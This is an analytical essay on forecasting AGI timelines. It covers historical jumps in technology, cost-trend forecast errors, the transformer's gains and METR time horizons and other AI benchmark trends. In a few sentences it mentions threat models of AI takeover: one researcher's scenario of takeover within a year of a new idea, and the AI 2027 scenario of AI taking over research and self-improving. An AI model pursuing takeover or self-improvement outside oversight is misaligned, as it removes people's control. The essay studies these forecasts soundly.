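### Whether AI will speed up discovery

All these methods estimate the rate of breakthroughs from the past, and that rate may change if AI can do research. Some of the clearest evidence that this has begun comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a test made up of research questions, with varying amounts of human help. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

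In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem (Jeannot, 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*). The 117-year half-life for conjectures comes from a period when people did nearly all the work, so it is probably too long for a conjecture open today.

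Some of the help from LLMs has been less impressive. Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Scientific American found that LLMs had contributed to them mostly through a powerful kind of literature search. In many other cases, the models combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

Solving a problem that somebody else has posed is also different from seeing that a field needs a new framework, and Jeannot thinks it is unproven that AI can do the second. He suggests giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and asking it to discover special relativity. Today's models were trained on text about relativity, so a fair test would require training a new one on much older and scarcer text. He doubts that an LLM would pass, because it recombines what it has learned, whereas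 Einstein had to abandon ideas about space and time that everyone took for granted.

That may be true of relativity, but AI's breakthroughs have been less radical. Researchers built the transformer largely from existing techniques, including attention, which dates from 2014. If the next paradigm is a similar combination, an AI system that recombines ideas well could help it arrive sooner.

How much AI speeds up discovery depends on how much of the work it can't speed up. Suppose a breakthrough takes eight years on average, and AI does half of the work ten times faster but doesn't help with the rest. The average falls to 4.4 years, with four for the unassisted half and 0.4 for the other. The chance of one breakthrough within ten years then rises from 71% to 90%, and the chance of three, one after another, from 13% to 40%. Even if AI did its half instantly, each breakthrough would still take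 four years on average.

AI could also make breakthroughs rarer. Jeannot worries that systems designed to work within existing frameworks will produce many small results while fewer people challenge those frameworks. He presents this as a risk and gives no measurements. A forecaster who takes the risk seriously should lower the estimated rate of paradigm shifts, even while papers and proofs are appearing faster.

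## Checking how often new methods break a trend

The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that you can add as many mail coaches as you like and never get a railway. He was right that railways did not develop out of coaches. Steam locomotives came from pumping engines, and the tracks came from wagonways on which horses pulled coal. But the first steam train on the Stockton and Darlington Railway, in 1825, averaged about 8 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a mail coach. So the speed of land travel did not jump that year, but the number of people who could travel in one vehicle rose enormously, to several hundred.

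We therefore can't tell whether performance will jump when a new method takes over just from knowing whether it descends from the old one. A forecaster who extends a trend mostly needs to know about the jump. If performance usually stays smooth when methods change, the forecast can be accurate even if nobody foresaw the breakthrough.

### Where new methods come from

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, and Thomas Kwa, of the AI testing organisation METR, argued online about whether small improvements to LLMs could add up to AGI. Ruthenis had predicted that small improvements would not be enough, and that in the 2030s a single new idea about AI design might lead to an AI takeover within a year.

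Ruthenis pointed out that evolution can turn one animal into a very different one through small changes in DNA, as long as every animal in between can survive. Training a neural network also works by many small adjustments. He thought inventors have no such gradual path and have to leap between designs. For example, nobody developed the aeroplane by improving carriages, or the atomic bomb by modifying TNT.

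Kwa replied that progress can be gradual without such a path if there are many separate improvements to find. His example was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate changes, which affected nearly every part of the model and the software that trains it. If the changes were equally useful, each one made training about 14% faster.

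The contest shows how quickly small improvements can add up, but the model was always a transformer, so we can learn little from it about what happens when one design replaces another. The contestants also began with a fairly old recipe and could borrow improvements that other people had already found.

Ruthenis answered that if progress always came from improving the best existing technology, horse breeders would have invented the car. Instead, engineers built cars from other technologies, and he expects AGI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour. Kwa agreed that technologies from a different line of development often win, but denied that performance usually jumps when they do. He said that cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, and that early refrigeration machines, which sometimes contaminated the ice with ammonia, had to compete with natural ice shipped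 from Maine.

Ruthenis then suggested an explanation that fits both views. A new method starts out promising in theory but bad in practice. People tinker with it, and customers switch only once it is slightly better than the old one. Performance is therefore about equal when they switch, however different the two methods are. He called this a guess, and a few examples can't confirm it. The explanation also works only if a slightly better version is possible. A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction, so nobody could have built one that was only slightly stronger than TNT.

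### A search for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, is the largest attempt to find out how often such jumps happen. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have made sudden progress. For each one, they chose a measure, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, and collected its past values.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

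Of the 38 trends they studied, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
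| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
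| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these involved a new method and some did not. The *Great Eastern* was a steamship, like many before it, but it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Conversely, a new method can take over without a jump. AlexNet, the deep neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its trend either. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an earlier drug already worked about as well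 but was much more unpleasant to take.

Superconductors are the most useful case for someone wondering about a missing idea. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. From 1911, the highest temperature at which one was known to work rose by about 0.4 degrees a year. A 1957 theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and the next year a related one worked above 90 kelvin. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

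The first ceramic was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. It was surprising mainly because nobody had expected this kind of material to superconduct so well. A forecast made in 1985 by extending the trend would have been badly wrong within two years, but anyone who noticed the strange material in 1986 had some warning that the trend might not hold.

After 1987 the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast as before. It seems to be common for progress to speed up after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She warns that she counted quickly and that somebody should check the result. If the count is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect unusually fast progress in the years after it, instead of assuming a return to the old rate.

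### How much depends on the measurement

The size of a jump depends on how the researcher extends the earlier trend. Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, for the same weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If power had kept quadrupling every thousand years, it would have taken about 5,600 years to get from twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times. If it had kept rising by the same amount every thousand years, it would have taken three million years.

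Nuclear weapons were far above the trend on either assumption, but the *Great Eastern* was not. British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody could have known in 1850 which curve was right, and a forecaster in 2026 has the same problem with any trend that seems to be speeding up.

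The choice of measure matters even more. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper source of explosive power than ordinary bombs. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Grace reports that jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This makes sense because an engineer with enough money can make one feature extreme by sacrificing the rest. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, but it was too inaccurate to hit much smaller than a city. For AGI forecasts, a jump in one test score is therefore less worrying than a jump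 in a measure that includes cost and reliability.

### Jumps that someone could have predicted

Some jumps happen because one steadily improving quantity crosses a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first had the range to cross without stopping. It was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped to reflect 16 years of steady progress at once.

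Missiles are an even clearer case, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The fastest aeroplane that could cross was far slower, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone could have predicted this jump by following the speed of rockets, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic.

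AI could produce a jump in the same way. If an AI system is already faster and better informed than a person at some job but too unreliable to work alone, a small improvement in reliability that crosses the threshold for working alone might suddenly increase the amount of work companies hand over. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds a similar argument weak, partly because companies can use a limited system alongside people long before it can replace them. Planes were no use for crossing an ocean until they could fly the whole way, but a programmer can use an AI that writes half of a program. The threshold matters most in jobs where half-finished or unsupervised work is worth little.

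### What the study says about the base rate

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its figures are too high for technology in general, and it calls them a loose upper bound. Even among these trends, the average one had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years, which suggests about a 1% chance of such a jump in any ten years.

But the average includes many centuries in which almost nothing happened. Most of the jumps came after 1800, when there was much more progress and better data. Grace also reports that large, robust jumps made up about 14% of the total progress in an average trend. If jumps depend more on the amount of progress than on the number of years, a fast-moving field will reach its next one sooner. In that case, 1% per decade is too low for AI, which has changed more in ten years than many of these technologies did in a century.

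In its essay on AGI, AI Impacts calls the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" and finds no convincing reason to expect AI to be different. The essay relied on an earlier count of only about five confirmed jumps. After the longer search, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

Some people reject this kind of base rate altogether, because the strength of the first nuclear bomb depended on the physics of uranium, and a list of the world's largest ships and bridges would not have helped predict it. This is a good objection if we know that AGI will work by some entirely new principle. Otherwise, the past is still a reasonable place to start, because most new technologies have not been like nuclear weapons. A forecaster who thinks AGI is a larger version of existing AI will therefore give this study much more weight than one who thinks it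 is a new kind of thing.

### Hanson on large and small steps

Robin Hanson, who asked AI researchers how far their fields had come, says in a September 2019 interview (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that most innovation consists of many small steps, with a few bigger ones now and then. He mentions records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest improvements are a small part of the total gain.

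Hanson also argues from citations. Most papers get few, and he says the most cited papers in every field get a fairly small share of the field's total. This is weaker evidence than the locomotives, because citations measure how many researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was a larger step than usual, but he thinks computer science had made steps of that size before.

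A goal is more likely to be reached surprisingly early if it depends on a few big steps than on many small ones. Suppose a goal takes 200 years on average. If it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely every year, there is a 22% chance of reaching it within 50 years. If it takes four equally hard discoveries, one after another, the chance falls to 2%. If it takes a hundred small ones, the short and long waits nearly cancel out, and the total will usually be within about 10% of 200 years.

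Someone who believes progress comes in small steps can therefore be much more confident about a date, but only after estimating how much work remains. Hanson thinks experienced researchers can roughly judge this. The estimates they gave in his survey have not held up well for language or vision, so a forecaster can agree with him that progress comes in small steps without accepting that AGI is centuries away.

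### Testing forecasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied forecast errors rather than jumps. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, they asked how wrong people would have been if they had simply extended past trends in cost. Their data include solar panels, transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals.

They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. K is the standard deviation of the shocks, which is roughly the size of a typical one. The shocks do not fade, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

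To make a forecast, they start from the latest cost and extend the average change over the past m years. The typical error after τ years is K√(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from the shocks that will happen between now and then. The second comes from misjudging the drift, because an error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. With 20 years of data, the formula gives:

| Years ahead (τ) | Part from later shocks | Part from misjudging the drift | Typical error |
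|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5K |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.9K |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 6.3K |

(The typical error is K times the square root of the two parts added together. It should be about 6% larger, because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data.)

Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year on average, with a K of 0.15. The middle forecast is that in ten years panels will cost 37% of what they do now. The typical error is 3.9 × 0.15, or 0.58 on the logarithmic scale, which means multiplying or dividing the forecast by about 1.8. The cost therefore has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 21% and 66% of today's.

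Dividing that error by the yearly drift converts it to time. An error of 0.58 is nearly six years of progress at 0.10 a year, so someone who predicts that solar panels will reach a certain price in ten years should expect to be wrong by about six years. Technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, but the shocks are usually somewhat smaller than the yearly drift, so a ten-year forecast for one of these technologies would typically be wrong by about three years.

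Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by pretending to be at every possible date in the past and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. They used only the last five yearly changes each time so that they could make many forecasts. After they scaled the errors by K and by the length of the forecast, the errors for technologies as different as transistors and polyester followed nearly the same distribution.

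They say the simple formula does "surprisingly well", but a version in which part of each shock carries over into the next year fits the errors better. If six-tenths of each shock carries over, the typical error after ten years rises from 3.9K to about 5.2K, so a forecaster who uses the simple formula may be too confident.

Farmer and Lafond's test includes technologies whose trends suddenly changed, and they concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. But they removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data showed no clear improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would improve clearly, so real forecasts would probably have done somewhat worse than those in the test.

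Farmer and Lafond's results seem to conflict with AI Impacts' list. For solar panels, a ten-year jump would be a shock nearly seven times as large as K, which should almost never happen if shocks follow a bell curve. They found little evidence of such extreme shocks, whereas AI Impacts found dozens of jumps of ten years or more. The most likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Cost per unit is an average across a whole industry and changes only when people can make the new product in quantity, but a single ship or gun can set a record for size or altitude.

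Neither study covers the period before a technology exists. In 1935, for example, nobody could plot the price of nuclear electricity. A cost trend is good evidence about whether an existing technology will improve, but much weaker evidence about when someone will invent a new one.

### Whether the transformer was a jump

The transformer is the best test in AI of whether a new method breaks a trend, because it replaced the main method of processing language. Before 2017, most of the best language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly.

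Researchers usually measure such a gain by how much computing it saves. If a transformer needs a tenth of the computing to predict text as well as an LSTM, the gain is tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimates the gain from transformers at about sevenfold. That was nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the time, and about a fifth of the total over nine years.

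Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote a 60-fold gain from the same study, so that study's estimate may have changed between versions. They also trained small LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so a language model's error always stays above some minimum. They found that ten times as much computing reduces the error above that minimum by about 19% for a transformer and about 14% for an LSTM.

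The transformer's advantage therefore grows with size. It was about eightfold at a poor level of performance and 29-fold at the better level that the larger models reached. Gundlach and colleagues extend the two curves to estimate an advantage of about 77-fold for the amount of computing developers used in 2017. For the amount used in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers.

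This looks more like a change of slope than a jump. The new design was only moderately better when the models were small, and its advantage grew as developers spent more. Kwa says the best results in predicting text over time also show no sudden break when transformers arrived. The rate of improvement may have changed, but by less than a factor of two. He thinks there is an even chance that the next big change in design will also affect only the slope. He estimates that Ruthenis's scenario would require progress to become about eight times faster.

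AI Impacts' unit gives a more complicated answer, because we have to choose a trend to compare the 77-fold gain with. Gundlach and colleagues report three rates that someone could use:

| Trend | Growth per year | Years of progress in a 77-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train notable models | 4.1-fold | 3 |
| All the algorithmic progress they estimate for 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 6 |
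| Only the improvements that help equally at every size | 1.09-fold | 50 |

The transformer produced about as much progress as three years of extra spending on computing, which would not count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. It also produced about as much progress as fifty years of the small improvements that people were making to algorithms. The middle row is misleading because the transformer itself accounts for most of the progress in that trend.

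In 2016, someone could have forecast AI performance fairly well by extending its past trend, without knowing about the transformer. But assuming that algorithms would improve only through small changes would have meant missing most of their improvement. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they could account for by 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. (They measure gains on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold gain counts equally.) They attribute another 16% to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

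This counts against the view of Hanson and Kwa, who expect most progress to come from many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from small improvements overlap. The gains they measured separately multiply to 21.7-fold, but the actual combined gain at small scale was only 7.9-fold.

Kwa's side can reasonably reply that researchers built the transformer largely from existing techniques, so comparing it with a plain LSTM treats several steps as one. Gundlach and colleagues also left out later versions of the LSTM, which might have narrowed the gap.

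Their estimates for large models are also very uncertain. The biggest model they trained had about 29 million adjustable numbers, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. If the difference between the two slopes is off by a quarter, their total gain for 2012–2023 could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold. Another version of this check gives a range from 17-fold to about two-million-fold. They also say that researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than their curve suggests. The growing advantage is plausible, but the exact figure of 352 is unreliable.

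If they are right, a steady trend in algorithms may partly be a trend in spending, because an old discovery can keep producing larger gains for years as developers build larger models. Even if nobody improves the best transformers, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% figure may be relying on ideas that nobody has had yet or on computing that nobody will pay for.

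A new method of this kind would also be easy to overlook, because it may seem only slightly better, or even worse, in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore recommend checking how an improvement changes with size. A forecaster can do this for a proposed successor to the transformer by asking for results at several sizes. A design that is behind at every size tested but catching up may matter more than one with a small, constant lead.

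## Using trend lines to forecast AI, and allowing for a missing breakthrough

Most people who expect AGI soon are extending a trend in what AI systems can do. Many who expect a long wait think the trend will stop short of AGI without an idea that is still missing. To weigh these views, a forecaster needs to know what the trends measure, how well they have predicted progress so far, and how much time to add for an idea that may be missing.

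### Time horizons

METR, the testing organisation where Thomas Kwa works, publishes one of the trends that AI forecasters use most. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a task of that length.

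METR gives each model software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, several times each, and fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes, so people can truthfully say that the same model has a horizon of 12 hours or of about 71 minutes, depending on which success rate they use.

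| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The first four figures come from METR's January update (2026), and the last includes a later correction. All are rough. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured people's times on only five of them and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had just 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell.

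The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software. It puts one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through that easy stretch in 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration that year may come from measuring progress by how long tasks take humans.

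### The Capabilities Index and tests that run out

The other widely used trend is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates it by combining each model's scores on at least four of more than three dozen tests. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score isn't a percentage, and nobody knows what score AGI would get.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. As a rule of thumb, a rise of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months, so the two trends agree fairly well.

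Epoch AI combines many tests because single ones soon become too easy to be useful. In January 2026, METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the new set nearly exhausted, and in May it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it replaced the set with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

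A model that scores 95% on a test has answered 95% of the questions somebody chose, so the score doesn't show how much of the distance to AGI has been covered. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. If progress continues at its current pace, models should exhaust a test built this way within a few years. Exhausting it is therefore good evidence that the trend is continuing but poor evidence of how much remains before AGI.

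### Testing the trend on a past year

Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 wanted to predict METR's best horizon a year later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just come out with a horizon of about one hour. That March, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives the following comparison:

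| Doubling time | Doublings in 346 days | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months (2019–2025) | 1.6 | About 3 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 3.9 | About 15 hours |
| Measured result | 3.6 | About 12 hours |

The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of four, and the one from the faster trend was too high by a quarter. This comparison overstates how well the faster trend would have predicted the result, because METR calculated that trend in January 2026 from data that already covered most of the year. The forecaster's only hint of the faster rate would have been a remark by Kwa and colleagues that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

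A fairer test of the 89-day rate starts from Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the data METR used to calculate it. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. At the 89-day rate, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days later, would have reached about 9.4 hours. At the seven-month rate, it would have reached 6.8 hours. Both predictions were too low, but with error bars this wide, one new model is weak evidence.

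The measured 12 hours is also uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% to correct a statistical mistake. Without the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 could have scored as much as 15 hours, almost exactly what the faster rate predicts. The figure for only the tasks METR has kept private is 7 hours 11 minutes, which would mean a doubling about every four months.

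The fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to growth over several years than to the newest model's score.

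### What the reasoning models changed

Anyone who extended the older trend missed a change in how models were trained. Late in 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checks how well each predicts later data. On three of the measures, including METR's horizons and the Capabilities Index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI can't isolate the cause, because developers made several changes within a few months. Epoch AI had earlier dated the index's acceleration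 to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

There was no sign of acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The faster trend may therefore not apply to work that is hard to check.

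We can measure this change in years of progress, as AI Impacts did for jumps. In June 2024 the best index score was 130. At 6 points a year it would have reached about 142 by June 2026, but it reached 162. The extra 20 points are worth nearly three and a half years of progress at the old rate. That is well short of the ten years AI Impacts required to count a jump, but it would make a five-year forecast badly wrong. Like the transformer, the reasoning models mattered mostly because they made the trend steeper.

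### Benchmarks and ordinary work

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these trends with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where his estimate allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

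Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it pays are skilled but new to the problem, and Naam accepts that somebody who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours could then take an insider 12 minutes. If that accounts for a factor of ten in the gap, a factor of three or four remains. Real work is also messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic marking.

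A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by only about five doublings. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 and shows when models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours). The second row assumes, for illustration, that Opus 4.6's true horizon on real work was 33 times shorter than METR's figure.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
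|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, as METR measured | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 22 minutes, if real work is 33 times harder | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |

The gap adds 20 months to the forecast at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test-based forecasts predicted. If he is right, even the last date in the table may be too early. But four months is a short period, and employees may have been giving the models harder work as the models improved.

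An AI with a month-long horizon wouldn't be AGI either. A person can keep working on a problem for years, so an AGI's horizon might have no limit. But a horizon that keeps doubling at a fixed rate never becomes infinite, so some forecasters assume that each doubling will take less time than the one before. METR warns in its note on limitations that we have little data on this. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing this assumption alone can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

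### Forecasts that have come due

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects progress to be fairly smooth, looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. They settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AIs had solved five of the six problems, which was enough for a gold-level score.

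Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both thought the outcome unlikely. He gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted their judgment equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. Christiano also put less than 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same question in a 2022 tournament. AI experts gave a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave it 2.3%. The superforecasters also gave probabilities of only 7% to 20% that AI would score as high as it did by 2025 on three other tests. These four misses probably share one cause, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

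Experts who extended a trend have been too cautious as well. One research team used data up to April 2026 to measure models' time horizon, the length of task they can do without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out that September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the most the test can measure, but even the estimate's lower limit of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

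Not every forecast has been too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. Naam says the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

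These grades conflict partly because they concern different predictions. Mowshowitz relies on a METR investigation of how fast Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but it is very unsure of that share.

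Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The scenario may therefore overestimate how well AI does ordinary work and underestimate how fast AI companies are improving test scores.

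### The dispute over missing ideas

Two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, debated in 2025 whether such trends can lead all the way to AGI. Demski gave a 50–60% chance of a dangerously capable general AI within about five years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies that much confidence.

He accepts that AI can do more tasks every year, but he thinks it does badly on truly new ones, and he asks what justifies extrapolating from familiar tasks to original thought. A child mostly works out for itself what a chair is and then learns the word, whereas a language model gets the concept from people who already have it. He thinks a strong mind probably needs several deep ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them through a vast search, and he sees little evidence that researchers have found most of them.

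He adds that people draw the wrong lesson from surprising successes. When a chatbot does something that seemed to require general intelligence, we should raise our opinion of the chatbot, but we should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we thought. For example, many people once expected that a machine would have to think broadly to beat the world chess champion, but the computer that did so in 1997 could only play chess.

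Demski agrees with much of this but thinks the weaknesses will yield. He points out that AI companies have changed method twice when one ran short, and he describes each change as raising a ceiling:

- A model that only imitates text is limited by what people can write.
- Training on human feedback, which produced ChatGPT in 2022, raised the limit to what people can recognise as good.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models of 2024, removed the need for a person to judge, at least on those tasks.

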